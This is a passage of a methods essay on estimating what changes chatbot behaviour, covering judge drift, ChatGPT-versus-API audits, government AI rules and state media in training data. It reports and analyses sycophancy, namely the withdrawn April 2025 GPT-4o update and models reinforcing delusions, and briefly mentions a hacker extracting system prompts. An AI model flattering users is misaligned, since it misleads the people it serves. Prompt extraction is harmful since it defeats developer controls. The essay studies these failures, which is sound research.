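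Sunkavalli predicted "silent drift", in which a new version marks more harshly or leniently while its agreement with humans stays the same. The prediction failed because agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases. Every judge ran on the same hosting platform, Amazon Bedrock, so the comparisons can't separate the effect of a new model from that of any change to the software that served it, a problem that studies of chatbots share.

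For a study that scores outputs with an AI judge,

measured change = real change + (judge's bias after − judge's bias before)

Suppose a researcher uses Sonnet to score a chatbot's neutrality each month, and moves from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 in the same month as a vendor switch. If the shift were as large as it was for essays, an unchanged chatbot's score would fall by 133 points out of 1,000. The real shift could be larger or smaller, because a judge's severity in Sunkavalli's study varied with the essay collection and even with the layout of the marking scheme.

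Using one judge for the whole record makes the last term zero. But Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a constant judge will still miss a change that falls entirely within its blind spots. Kaplan also recommends a null test, in which the researcher scores two separate samples from an unchanged model. The difference between their scores should be close to zero, and its size shows how much apparent change noise alone can produce.

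This is another reason to save every raw answer and score them all at the end. A researcher who needs scores during the study can have each new judge re-mark a fixed set of old answers. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to reliably detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the 19-point shift in Opus took about 100. Calibrating each version against 100 human-marked essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, though a single calibration could still be off by about 13 points.

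A comparison chatbot may not fix the problem. Subtracting one chatbot's scores from the other's removes the effect of a change of judge only if the change shifts both chatbots' scores equally. On two of the four English essay sets, judges were harsher towards better essays than towards weaker ones, so a new judge might well treat two chatbots differently. A hosted judge may also become unavailable, as Sonnet 4 did for Sunkavalli partway through the study, which is an argument for running an open-weight judge on the researcher's own computer.

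### One release measured through two interfaces

The estimated effect of a release can also depend on where researchers measure it. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how GPT-4o and GPT-5 respond to people drifting into delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another AI model played the user in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Half went through the API, and research assistants copied the other half into ChatGPT by hand. Two assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviours, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, such as suggesting outside help, and rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

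| Average total per reply | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour, API | 12.70 | 1.95 | −10.75 |
| Harmful behaviour, ChatGPT | 7.40 | 2.26 | −5.14 |
| Helpful behaviour, API | 0.29 | 5.05 | +4.76 |
| Helpful behaviour, ChatGPT | 2.39 | 3.22 | +0.83 |

GPT-5 shows less harmful behaviour in both ChatGPT and the API, but the estimated improvement is twice as large in the API. The two estimates differ by 5.6 points, with a standard error of about 2, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Helpful behaviour improved a lot in the API, but the change in ChatGPT is small enough to be noise.

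OpenAI presented the API models in its documentation as the ones behind ChatGPT, but Kirgis and colleagues list several things that could still have differed, including system prompts, safety filters and a router that sends sensitive conversations to another model. The gap between ChatGPT and the API appeared within a single round of testing, whereas Grok's web and API scores differed in a comparison across dates. The ChatGPT figures are therefore the better choice for studying ordinary users, even though 14 conversations per condition is a small sample and the human graders agreed only moderately.

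The API results also changed over time. In mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5's launch, a test found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in the model. By early October, helpful behaviour was more common in response to the same opening messages. GPT-4o's results stayed roughly the same, which makes a fault in the testing software less likely. The same dated version of GPT-5 graded both rounds.

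The API name gpt-5-chat-latest always pointed to whichever version OpenAI was then using in ChatGPT. A study that treated GPT-5's launch as the event would have reached opposite conclusions about GPT-5's balance of behaviour depending on whether it took its "after" readings in August or October. OpenAI faced heavy criticism and a lawsuit over delusions and self-harm in those months, but the audit dates the change only to within about two months and can't show whether either caused it.

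### Releases with one documented change

The effect of a single change would be easiest to isolate if a developer changed only one ingredient between releases and said so. If a company published two versions with the same training text, methods and system prompt but different annotators, the difference in their behaviour would directly estimate the annotators' effect. No developer appears to have documented such a release.

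Companies may already have much of what they would need to separate the effects of individual adjustments. If OpenAI tests its adjustments separately before combining them, it must have had models or measurements for each one. Publishing how each adjustment changed a few behaviours would be more useful to outsiders than the usual release notes.

Even then, the separate effects need not add up to the effect of the package:

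effect of A and B together = effect of A alone + effect of B alone + interaction

If new ratings alone raise flattery by 2 points, a new memory feature alone raises it by 1, and the two together raise it by 10, the interaction is 7 points. Neither change produces those 7 points alone, so a report that measured each change separately would badly underestimate the increase users were about to see.

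In controlled experiments, Kaplan further trained two small open-weight models on medical advice, varying only the share of it that was subtly harmful. Llama 3.1 8B behaved worse as the share rose. Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, gave answers indistinguishable from those of a copy trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. Its behaviour worsened at 90%. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same trained Qwen models shifted steadily as the harmful share rose.

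A release that changes how long a model reasons by default could hide the influence of new annotators or make an older influence visible. Researchers should keep the reasoning setting the same across versions where they can, and test with reasoning both on and off.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT strikingly flattering and withdrew it within days. This is an unusually well-described case of users' ratings influencing a model's behaviour.

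For this update, OpenAI added another reward signal to its reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The company says this feedback can favour agreeable answers. It also believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The weights matter a great deal here. Take two invented answers to somebody with a poor business plan:

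| | Primary score | User feedback score | Total with 25% weight on users | Total with 30% weight on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 8 | 4 | 7.00 | 6.80 |
| Flattering answer | 6 | 9 | 6.75 | 6.90 |

Users like the flattering answer equally well in both cases. Shifting five percentage points of weight is enough to turn it from the lower-scoring answer into the higher-scoring one, and reinforcement learning then makes it more common. In the terms used here, users' preferences are the influence and the reward signal is the mediator, but OpenAI decided how much weight the signal got.

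This explanation is OpenAI's own, and the company called it an early assessment. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account added that the update included fresher data and changes to memory, and that each change may have played a part. OpenAI had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports how much flattery increased or how the model behaved without the thumbs signal.

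A release followed by its withdrawal can still give a better estimate than a release alone. The researcher compares the middle period with the average of the periods on either side:

effect of the package = middle − (before + after) / 2

If 20% of answers to a fixed set of prompts were flattering before the update, 50% while it was in use and 24% after it was withdrawn, its estimated effect is 50 − 22 = 28 percentage points, where 22 is the average of the before and after figures. Using this average removes a steady trend if the before and after periods are equally far in time from the update period. An outside event could produce the same pattern only if it began and ended on almost the same days as the update.

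The actual dates make this less tidy:

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours |

Researchers would have had roughly two days, mostly over a weekend, when every user had the update and OpenAI had not yet tried to correct it. Answers collected on Monday would reflect a mix of the updated model, the edited prompt and, as the day went on, the restored version.

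The system prompt also complicates the "after" period, because OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept Sunday's edit when it restored the old model. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences. If he was right, users went back to the earlier model but not the earlier prompt, so the "before" and "after" periods are not the same condition.

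The cleanest comparison in the episode may be between answers given in the few hours before and after Sunday's edit. The prompt changed while the model stayed the same, so researchers with a record of that night's answers could have estimated the prompt's effect. That estimate would measure OpenAI's direct influence rather than the users' mediated influence.

The withdrawal can't show how many of the 28 points came from each part of the update, because OpenAI introduced and removed the thumbs signal, the memory changes and the fresher data together. To isolate the effect of users' ratings, OpenAI would have to train a version that lacked the thumbs signal but was otherwise identical.

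OpenAI has better evidence on the combined effect of the changes. Before launch, it ran an A/B test that gave a small number of users the new model while others kept the old one. The results looked good, but the company judged them by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn more thumbs up would likely do well on that test even if it flattered users. If OpenAI kept the conversations, it could score both groups' answers for flattery and estimate the total effect without relying on dates.

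After watching users' feedback over the weekend, OpenAI withdrew the update because it flattered users. Users had therefore influenced ChatGPT in opposite directions, first through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training and then through their reaction to the result. For outputs that played no part in the decision, such as hedging on police budgets, the timing of the withdrawal is closer to accidental, so comparing outputs before, during and after the update is more convincing.

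### Uneven exposure within one release

A release reaches all users at about the same time, but what went into it may not affect all users or topics equally. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, uses this idea to study a commercial question at Google, whether a better model makes people use a product more. A simple before-and-after comparison can't answer this because a launch also brings advertising and press coverage.

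Tribbia's estimator relies on people using the same model for different tasks. It gives each user a quality score:

Q = Σ (share of the user's work in a task × the model's quality at that task)

If a version scores 4.4 for coding and 3.8 for creative writing, someone who spends 80% of their time on coding and 20% on creative writing gets 0.8 × 4.4 + 0.2 × 3.8 = 4.28. Someone who spends 20% on coding and 80% on creative writing gets 3.92. The estimator subtracts the version's average score from each user's score and tests whether users with higher scores are more active. A separate term for each version accounts for anything that affects all its users equally, including publicity.

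Researchers measure the shares in a period before the versions under study and then hold them fixed. Otherwise, people who took up coding because the new model was good at it would appear to have been more exposed all along. Economists call this a shift-share design.

Tribbia tested it on simulated data for 100,000 users, with a true effect of 1.0. The main estimates ranged from 0.81 to 0.88, and correcting for errors in the usage shares brought one of them to 1.02. Leaving out the version terms gave 0.63, and using current rather than fixed shares gave 0.62. The correction can also make an estimate worse. It moved one for session length from 0.396, which was almost exactly right, to 0.459.

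The simulation also satisfied the method's main assumption, which real users may not. Coders' and writers' activity might change differently over time for reasons unrelated to the model. Even if a release improved every task by the same amount, the scores of coders and writers would still differ, so the estimate would come from comparing different kinds of people. Young, Ngatia and Dillon (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*. They had data from a randomised rollout and from users who chose the same feature themselves, and found that methods like these can recover the true effect, but only with careful modelling choices.

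To study influence on outputs, a researcher could replace users with topics, and quality with each topic's exposure to the ingredient of interest. Using the change in answers between versions, rather than their level, avoids comparing topics that were always different:

change in topic's answers = a + b × topic's exposure + error

Here is how that might look after a release that includes ratings from a new annotation vendor:

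| Topic | Share of ratings from the new vendor | Rise in neutral answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | 0% | 4 points |
| School uniforms | 20% | 6 points |
| Police budgets | 40% | 8 points |
| Immigration | 60% | 10 points |

Neutrality rose by 7 points on average. The fitted line has a = 4 and b = 0.1, so each extra percentage point of exposure goes with a further rise of 0.1 points. At the average exposure of 30%, the vendor's ratings account for 3 points. The other 4 points occurred even where the vendor supplied no ratings, and might come from a new system prompt.

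That reading holds only if nothing else in the release followed the same pattern. If the developer sent its most contentious topics to the new vendor and also rewrote the guidelines for those topics, b would include the effect of the new guidelines. Spillover between topics would make the estimate too low, because any hedging that the model carried over to zoning would be counted in a. Researchers should set the exposure figures before looking at the answers, as Tribbia does with usage shares.

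Developers hold the figures this design needs, and nobody seems to have published a study that applies it to a model's outputs. Outsiders might manage a rougher version by comparing languages. If a vendor's contract covered only German and Spanish ratings, answers in those languages should change more than answers in Polish, although what a model learns in one language often carries over to others.

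OpenAI could apply the same reasoning to its withdrawn update. If the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was responsible, flattery should have risen most in the kinds of conversation where users had most often rewarded agreement. Memory might also have had its largest effect in those conversations, so the company would need to make the comparison among accounts with memory switched off.

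## New laws and government orders

New laws and orders have an advantage over model releases as events in natural experiments because anyone can read what they demand. But governments seldom alter an AI system themselves. Staff at the developer have to decide what the rule requires and then change something, and outsiders rarely know how long each step takes.

### From a rule to an answer

If a government orders developers to make their chatbots treat political questions neutrally, a developer may comply, argue that it already complies, go to court or stop selling in that market. If it changes its product, the method largely determines when the answers change. Staff can edit a system prompt in an evening, as OpenAI did when ChatGPT became too flattering, while a filter may take a few weeks to build and test. New preference annotation doesn't affect answers until the next model release. The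 same rule could therefore change different companies' answers in different months.

Some evidence shows how quickly companies change their privacy policies after regulators act, but it doesn't cover their chatbots' answers. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares edits across 74 past versions of AI companies' privacy policies with a timeline of 18 product launches and regulatory actions. Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023 for allegedly breaking European privacy law. A month later, OpenAI added explanations of its legal basis for using data and notices about model training and children's consent. In August 2024, Ireland's regulator went to court over the use of Europeans' data from X to train Grok, and xAI added a section for Europe to its policy nearly three months later. Edits linked to new products usually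 appeared at launch, presumably because companies prepare the paperwork in advance.

Tao and colleagues treat these matches as correlations, and the timing alone is weak evidence. OpenAI had 22 versions of its policy between February 2021 and June 2025, or about one every two and a half months. If they were evenly spaced, there would be a 40% chance of a new version within a month of any randomly chosen date. xAI revised its policy about as often, so it would probably have made some edit within three months of the Irish case anyway. The content of the revisions is more persuasive, since a section on the legal basis for using Europeans' data is just what a European regulator would want.

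The study also found passages in xAI's and Alibaba's policies that closely resemble passages in an earlier Anthropic policy. A company that borrows another's legal wording may also copy its response to a rule, which would make the copying company's system a poor comparison.

### Four dates for one rule

Officials propose a rule, adopt it, start applying it and eventually enforce it. The effect need not arrive on any of these dates. Anticipation, which is behaviour that changes before the event because people expected the event, brings it forward, and slow compliance delays it. Here is an invented chatbot whose developer responds a little at every stage:

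| Period | Neutral answers |
|---|---|
| Before the proposal | 60% |
| Between proposal and adoption | 64% |
| Between adoption and application | 70% |
| Between application and the first penalty | 73% |
| After the first penalty | 75% |

If nothing else affected the answers, the rule raised neutrality by 15 points. But a researcher who compares the periods before and after adoption will find a rise of 6 points, and one who uses the date of application will find only 3. Measuring all 15 requires a baseline from before anyone expected the rule. That makes the study longer, which gives new models and news events more time to change the answers. Publishing an estimate for every stage lets readers see how much the result depends on the choice of date.

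Anticipation might also explain the week-long rise in GPT-5's abortion refusals that AI Watchman recorded during the Texas debate, if OpenAI made the model more cautious because it expected the bill to pass. The legislature did later pass the bill, but a company preparing for a law would have had little reason to undo the change after a week. It is also unclear what a law about access to medication would have required of a chatbot repeating a Wikipedia page.

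A brief fault or a filter that OpenAI quickly corrected would fit the pattern better. Metaxa and Engler suggest that the episode may reflect an internal policy decision. A state law that did bind chatbots would allow a better test, because researchers could send the same prompts from accounts in Texas and in other states. They could repeat the comparison whenever another legislature took up a similar bill.

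### The US order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed an order on AI purchasing on 23 July 2025. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) tells federal agencies to buy only language models developed in accordance with two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
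- **Ideological neutrality.** Models should not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers should not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order works through procurement and does not regulate what companies offer to the public. Agencies write its principles into their contracts, and if a vendor breaks the terms and fails to correct the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. However, the order allows vendors to meet the neutrality principle's requirement for openness about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. A company might therefore comply without changing any answers, so an estimated effect of zero would not prove that it had ignored the order.

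The White House budget office supplied the details in December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies to request at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. An agency can also request system prompts, the results of bias tests and any changes the company made to comply with another government's rules.

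If agencies published these disclosures with dates, researchers could use them to identify which step of the path a company had altered. Researchers would still need to check the disclosures, because a vendor can choose the test on which its model looks most neutral. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

Agencies then adopted the guidance at different speeds. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own letter in May. The Pentagon followed in October with templates for contracts, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. The order therefore has a long list of possible event dates:

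| Date | Step | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | Trump signs the order | Companies can begin to adapt, but no contract has to include the terms |
| 11 December 2025 | The budget office issues its guidance, three weeks late | New requests for bids and new orders must include the terms |
| 11 March 2026 | Deadline for agencies to update their purchasing policies | More agencies should apply the terms consistently |
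| May 2026 | The Department of Energy issues its letter | The department's purchases |
| June 2026 | The General Services Administration (GSA) proposes a contract rule | Nothing binding yet, though vendors can see what may come |
| 20 October 2026 | The Pentagon issues its templates | Military purchases |
| 11 December 2027 | The budget office's guidance expires unless renewed | Companies may undo their changes |

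Even the date the guidance took effect depends on the definition. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, lists it as in force from 11 March 2026, but it covered new requests for bids from the day after its publication in December. A researcher who used the March date would count three months of possible compliance as part of the period before the guidance took effect.

Existing contracts may offer better dates. Vought tells agencies to add the terms to these contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend them. The parties usually agree on option dates when they first sign, which in many cases was before the order existed. The date by which a company had to accept the terms may therefore be unrelated to how its chatbot was behaving at the time. To use these dates, researchers would need the contract records and would have to exclude any company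 that had already accepted the terms in another contract.

Enforcement could eventually give researchers very precise dates to work with. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that the Pentagon's terms give a contractor 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that may break the rules. If the Pentagon published these notices, researchers could compare the model's answers just before and after each one. They should use fresh prompts on the same topic, because the answer that led to the complaint may have been unusually bad by chance.

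### Which companies the order exposed

The order names no companies, but it affects those that sell language models to federal agencies, including many that run another company's model. The GSA had received more than 75 comments on its proposed rule by the August deadline, and *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft among the critics. The Business Software Alliance, which represents companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Oracle, Salesforce and IBM, also asked for changes, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reported in *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). These names suggest which companies the rule might affect, but a company can object without holding a contract that the rule would cover.

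Palantir complained that the GSA would hold it responsible for other companies' models, which it does not control. A platform company might comply by adding its own system prompt or filter. Federal employees would then get different answers while the public version of the model stayed the same. A researcher who tested only the public version would miss the effect.

Anthropic's exposure changed during this period. The company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI, 商傳媒 reports. Trump called it a "woke" company and temporarily ordered agencies to stop using its technology. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. In October 2026 it was still asking an appeals court to rehear its case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

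Anthropic may be a poor comparison company, even though it lost federal business over military use rather than over its chatbot's political answers. The president has called the company woke, which gives it a separate reason to make its chatbot look neutral. It may have been under more pressure than the companies that kept their contracts.

A comparison between countries is unlikely to help. Developers generally serve the same trained model around the world, so if OpenAI retrained a model to satisfy a US agency, users in Brazil would get the retrained model too, which leaves no unexposed version. The comparison has to come from other developers, from other prompts or from both. In this invented example, the outcome is the share of answers that decline to choose between two options:

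| | Political questions | Questions about which laptop to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with federal contracts | 60% → 76% (+16) | 20% → 25% (+5) |
| Other developers | 55% → 61% (+6) | 22% → 24% (+2) |
| Difference between the changes | **10 points** | **3 points** |

The contractors' chatbots also became more reluctant to choose a laptop, so some of the 10 points may reflect a general increase in caution. The triple-differences estimate, 10 − 3 = 7 points, is the part specific to politics.

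Researchers could also compare political topics. The order mentions race, sex, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism, but not tariffs or farm subsidies. If contractors were responding to its wording, their models' answers should change more on the subjects it names. Prompts based on the notorious outputs that the order cites would make poor tests. One example, a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in images, sounds like Google's Gemini. Google suspended Gemini's images of people after users publicised such pictures, so a study with a baseline from that period could credit the order with a correction that Google had made independently.

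The choice of comparison developers is the weakest part of this design. A company without a federal contract may adapt in the hope of getting one, which would make the estimated effect too small. Developers of free open-weight models may be less exposed, because the guidance does not require agencies to apply the terms to models they obtain under a free open-source licence. But agencies are still supposed to check such models against the two principles. There are also few developers of either kind to compare.

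### What the published measurements can show

*Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, comes fairly close to a before-and-after measurement of the order's effect. It compares seven chatbots' results on two political quizzes, given around the autumn of 2025, with a 2024 analysis by David Rozado. ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini had not moved meaningfully to the right. Grok had moved right on the 62-question Political Compass Test, but the Pew Research Center's shorter quiz still classified it as an "establishment liberal".

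This is weak evidence that the order had no effect. The test seems to have taken place before the December guidance, when no agency yet had to put the terms in a contract, so it could have detected only changes made in anticipation. The baseline also came from older models, and other things besides the order had changed since 2024.

The quizzes were also badly suited to measuring neutrality. If a chatbot would not choose an answer, the researchers told it to pick one up to five more times. A chatbot that had become more neutral might have refused at first and then given its old answer when pressed, so its score would not have changed. Gemini kept refusing throughout. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025, refused far more often than Claude Sonnet 4 had. This was a clear move away from taking sides, but Brookings could only suggest that Anthropic had added safeguards.

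Elon Musk's direct influence is a more obvious explanation for Grok's move to the right than the order, and it accounts for at least part of the change. In July 2025, Musk called one of Grok's answers "idiotic" and promised to fix it in the morning. He released a new version the next day, and its answer to the same question about threats to Western civilization changed from misinformation to low birth rates. The New York Times compared answers to political questions from the May and July versions and found that more than half had moved to the right.

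*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) also found that Grok's political behaviour changed between releases. The comparison was possible only because the researcher had saved conversations with Grok 3, which nobody can query any more. The change disappeared from the average when refusals counted as neutral answers with a score of 5. Under that scoring, a chatbot that refuses every question would average 5, and so would one whose answers score 2 half the time and 8 the other half. Studies of neutrality rules should therefore report refusals separately.

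Other analyses measured models only after the order. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models in role-play scenarios on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. Grok averaged −7.81, but its scores varied so much across the 20 scenarios that this average could easily be due to chance. According to 商傳媒, a Washington Post analysis found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave a left-leaning view 43% of the time and both sides 47%, but never a right-leaning view alone.

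These figures suggest that several leading models still leaned left after the order, but they can't show whether those models would have leaned further left without it. They could serve as a baseline for a later step, such as the Pentagon's templates, if researchers repeat the same prompts with the same scoring.

### Rules that bind one region

A rule is easier to study when it makes a company offer a different product in one region. China's July 2026 rules on human-like AI services might create such a difference if a company runs one app for China and another for the rest of the world. Researchers would need to start recording both apps' behaviour before the company began adapting to the rules.

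Suppose the share of test conversations in which a companion chatbot claims to have feelings falls from 40% before the rules to 10% afterwards in the Chinese app, and from 42% to 37% in the overseas app. The estimated effect is −30 − (−5) = −25 percentage points. The parallel-trends assumption is more believable if both apps run the same underlying model. If the company found it simpler to apply the Chinese rules everywhere, both apps would change and the estimate would shrink towards zero.

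Comparing languages is easier than comparing regions, but it answers a different question. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) found wording aligned with the Chinese state in 15.98% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.85% of answers to English ones. Refusals were slightly less common in Chinese (3.38% versus 4.87%), so a study that counted only refusals would have missed this pattern or even suggested the opposite.

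This gap was about the same size whatever the model's origin, so it should not be treated as the effect of Chinese regulation. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that all 11 of its models, including the American ones, gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English. Rules for Chinese companies are unlikely to explain the American models' answers, but Chinese-language training text could affect both Chinese and American models. To isolate the effect of a regional rule, researchers should ask both versions of the product the same questions in the same language.

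### State media, an influence without a date

The Chinese state has influenced what people publish for decades, so there is no day on which its influence on training text began. Without a date to use, Waight and colleagues tested separate links between state media and chatbots' answers:

| Link | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| State media is in training data | Match an open dataset, CulturaX, against about 730,000 articles that the state had scripted or curated | 3.1 million Chinese documents match, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia |
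| Commercial models have probably trained on it | Give a model the first ten words of a 20-word phrase typical of state media | Models complete 3% to almost 10% of the phrases |
| Training on it changes answers | Continue pretraining a small open model on scripted news | Answers become more favourable to China's government |
| Commercial models show the expected pattern | Ask about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English | The Chinese answer is more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus |

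Between 3% and 24% of documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions matched state material, while documents about football and the weather stayed close to the overall rate of 1.64%. The overall rate therefore understates how much of the text on Chinese politics the state has shaped.

The phrase test matters because companies don't publish their training data. Models completed phrases from state media at least as often as common phrases from the Chinese web, which suggests their training data contained a good deal of both. But a model can memorise a slogan without producing the same opinion when asked about the subject, so this test doesn't show an effect on answers.

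In the pretraining experiment, training on scripted news in simplified Chinese had its largest effects on answers in Chinese, with some spillover into Japanese and less into Korean. This order matches how much written vocabulary each language shares with simplified Chinese. The result also supports the comparison between languages. If state media has influenced commercial models in the same way, their answers should be more favourable to the government in Chinese than in English, and the audits found this difference.

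In the audits, human judges also compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions that were not about China. They picked the Chinese version as more favourable about half the time, as they would by chance, so the model was evidently not just more positive about everything in Chinese. The pattern of more favourable answers in Chinese also held for questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. Neither check rules out the influence of ordinary Chinese text.

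The team then looked for the same pattern in 37 other countries, choosing languages with at least 70% of their speakers in one country. They asked about each country in its own language and in English, using about 134 prompts per country, and had an AI judge decide which answer was more favourable to that country's government or institutions. The local-language answer tended to be more favourable than the English one where the press was less free. This held for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, and also when the team replaced English with Chinese or Spanish.

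Asking about the same country in two languages removes anything that affects both answers equally, such as the country's general reputation, but not differences that come with the language. Countries with little press freedom also differ from the others in many ways besides state control of the media. They may be poorer, for example, or have less text online in their own language. Waight and colleagues therefore call this result correlational. They also note that competition between news outlets can create demand for negative news, so some of the pattern may come from harsh coverage in countries with a free press rather than flattering coverage elsewhere. The audit used thousands of prompts, but it has only 37 countries to separate these explanations.

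The original audits ran in 2023 and 2024, so co-author Solomon Messing built a website that repeats the main tests on newer models. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89. A correlation this strong means that the countries lie close to a straight line when plotted, but it doesn't establish whether a chatbot's answers would change if one country freed its press, or by how much.

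The newer models also completed far more of the state media phrases, and all of them still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China of nine models in both languages. A language effect alone wouldn't make it more favourable than its rivals in English, but Chinese regulation could, as could DeepSeek's own choice of training text.

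A natural experiment on state media would need a sudden change in what a country's outlets publish or in what web crawlers can collect from them. Researchers could look for such a change in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, which has 118 million articles in 114 languages. Among the state media pages in its English web data, the share from outlets under editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. That rise took 12 years, but individual outlets may have lost their independence within weeks.

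Researchers could train copies of a small open model on an outlet's articles from before and after such a change. With commercial models, they would have to wait for a release trained on the newer articles, and its training data would probably still include the older articles. Waight and colleagues expect this kind of influence to be strongest for languages with little training text and few speakers outside one country, so a takeover of a major outlet in such a language would be the most promising event to study.

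## Separating the mediated effect from the event's other effects

Difference-in-differences estimates an event's total effect. If hedging rises by 12 points after a change of annotation vendor, the rise may therefore combine the effects of the new annotators' preferences, rewritten guidelines, and more or less careful work.

In an invented example, the outcome is the share of answers that hedge, and the mediator is the reward model's preference for hedging. The researcher measures that preference by collecting matched pairs of answers to the same question, one hedged and one direct, and recording how often the reward model scores the hedged answer higher.

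| | Before the switch | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging, exposed chatbot | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Hedging, comparison chatbot | 48% | 51% | 3 points |
| **Difference in hedging** | | | **12 points** |
| Reward preference, exposed chatbot | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Reward preference, comparison chatbot | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| **Difference in reward preference** | | | **0.20** |

The developer also rewrote its guidelines when it changed vendor. The new version told the people who write demonstrations to hedge more, but gave raters no new instructions. In a second chatbot, which used the new demonstrations but kept the old vendor's ratings, hedging rose by 4 points relative to the comparison. That leaves 12 − 4 = 8 points for the reward model:

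mediated effect per unit of reward preference = (12 − 4) / 0.20 = 40 points

A full unit would take the reward model from never preferring the hedged answer to always preferring it, so the estimate is easier to read as 4 points of hedging for every 0.10 increase. A researcher who didn't know about the rewrite would calculate 12 / 0.20 = 60 and overstate the reward model's influence by half.

Few researchers will have a second chatbot like this. Without one, they need to define the two parts precisely and make assumptions that let them estimate each.

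### Natural and controlled effects

Write M(1) for the reward preference after the switch and M(0) for what it would have been without the switch. Y(d, m) is the hedging rate when the reward preference is m, with d = 1 if everything else about the switch happened and d = 0 if it didn't. Deng, Wei and Ouyang (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences with a Mediator*, define the effects as averages over the exposed group:

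total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

natural direct effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1))

In the example, the exposed chatbot's hedging rate would have reached 53% without the switch, and its reward preference would have reached 0.52. That gives four possible worlds:

| | Reward preference of 0.52 | Reward preference of 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| Old demonstrations | 53% | 61% |
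| New demonstrations | 57% | 65% |

The natural indirect effect is the move along the top row, from 53% to 61%. This is how much hedging would have risen if the switch had changed only the reward model's preference. The natural direct effect is the move down the right-hand column, from 61% to 65%. This is how much the rest of the switch added once the reward model had its new preference.

The effects can also be calculated by going through the table in the other order. Huber, Schelker and Strittmatter (2019), in *Direct and Indirect Effects based on Changes-in-Changes*, set out both routes, which give different answers if the mediator and the other changes reinforce each other. If the bottom left cell were 55%, one route would give a direct effect of 2 points at the old preference and an indirect effect of 10 points with the new demonstrations. The other would give a direct effect of 4 points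 at the new preference and an indirect effect of 8 points with the old demonstrations. Both routes add up to 12 points, so a study should report which one it used.

A controlled direct effect holds the mediator at one chosen value:

controlled direct effect at m = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)

This would interest a developer that plans to keep its reward model's preference at 0.60 and wants to know how much the new demonstrations would still change hedging. It doesn't split the total effect into the mediated effect and the event's other effects, because it leaves out how far the switch moved the preference.

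The difficult quantity to estimate is Y(0, M(1)), the hedging rate if the vendor switch had changed only the reward model. Researchers who study people can't observe the equivalent outcome. A developer could measure it by training a copy of the model with the old demonstrations and the new reward model. Outsiders can't do this, so they have to infer the rate from a comparison system.

### Why adding the mediator to a regression can mislead

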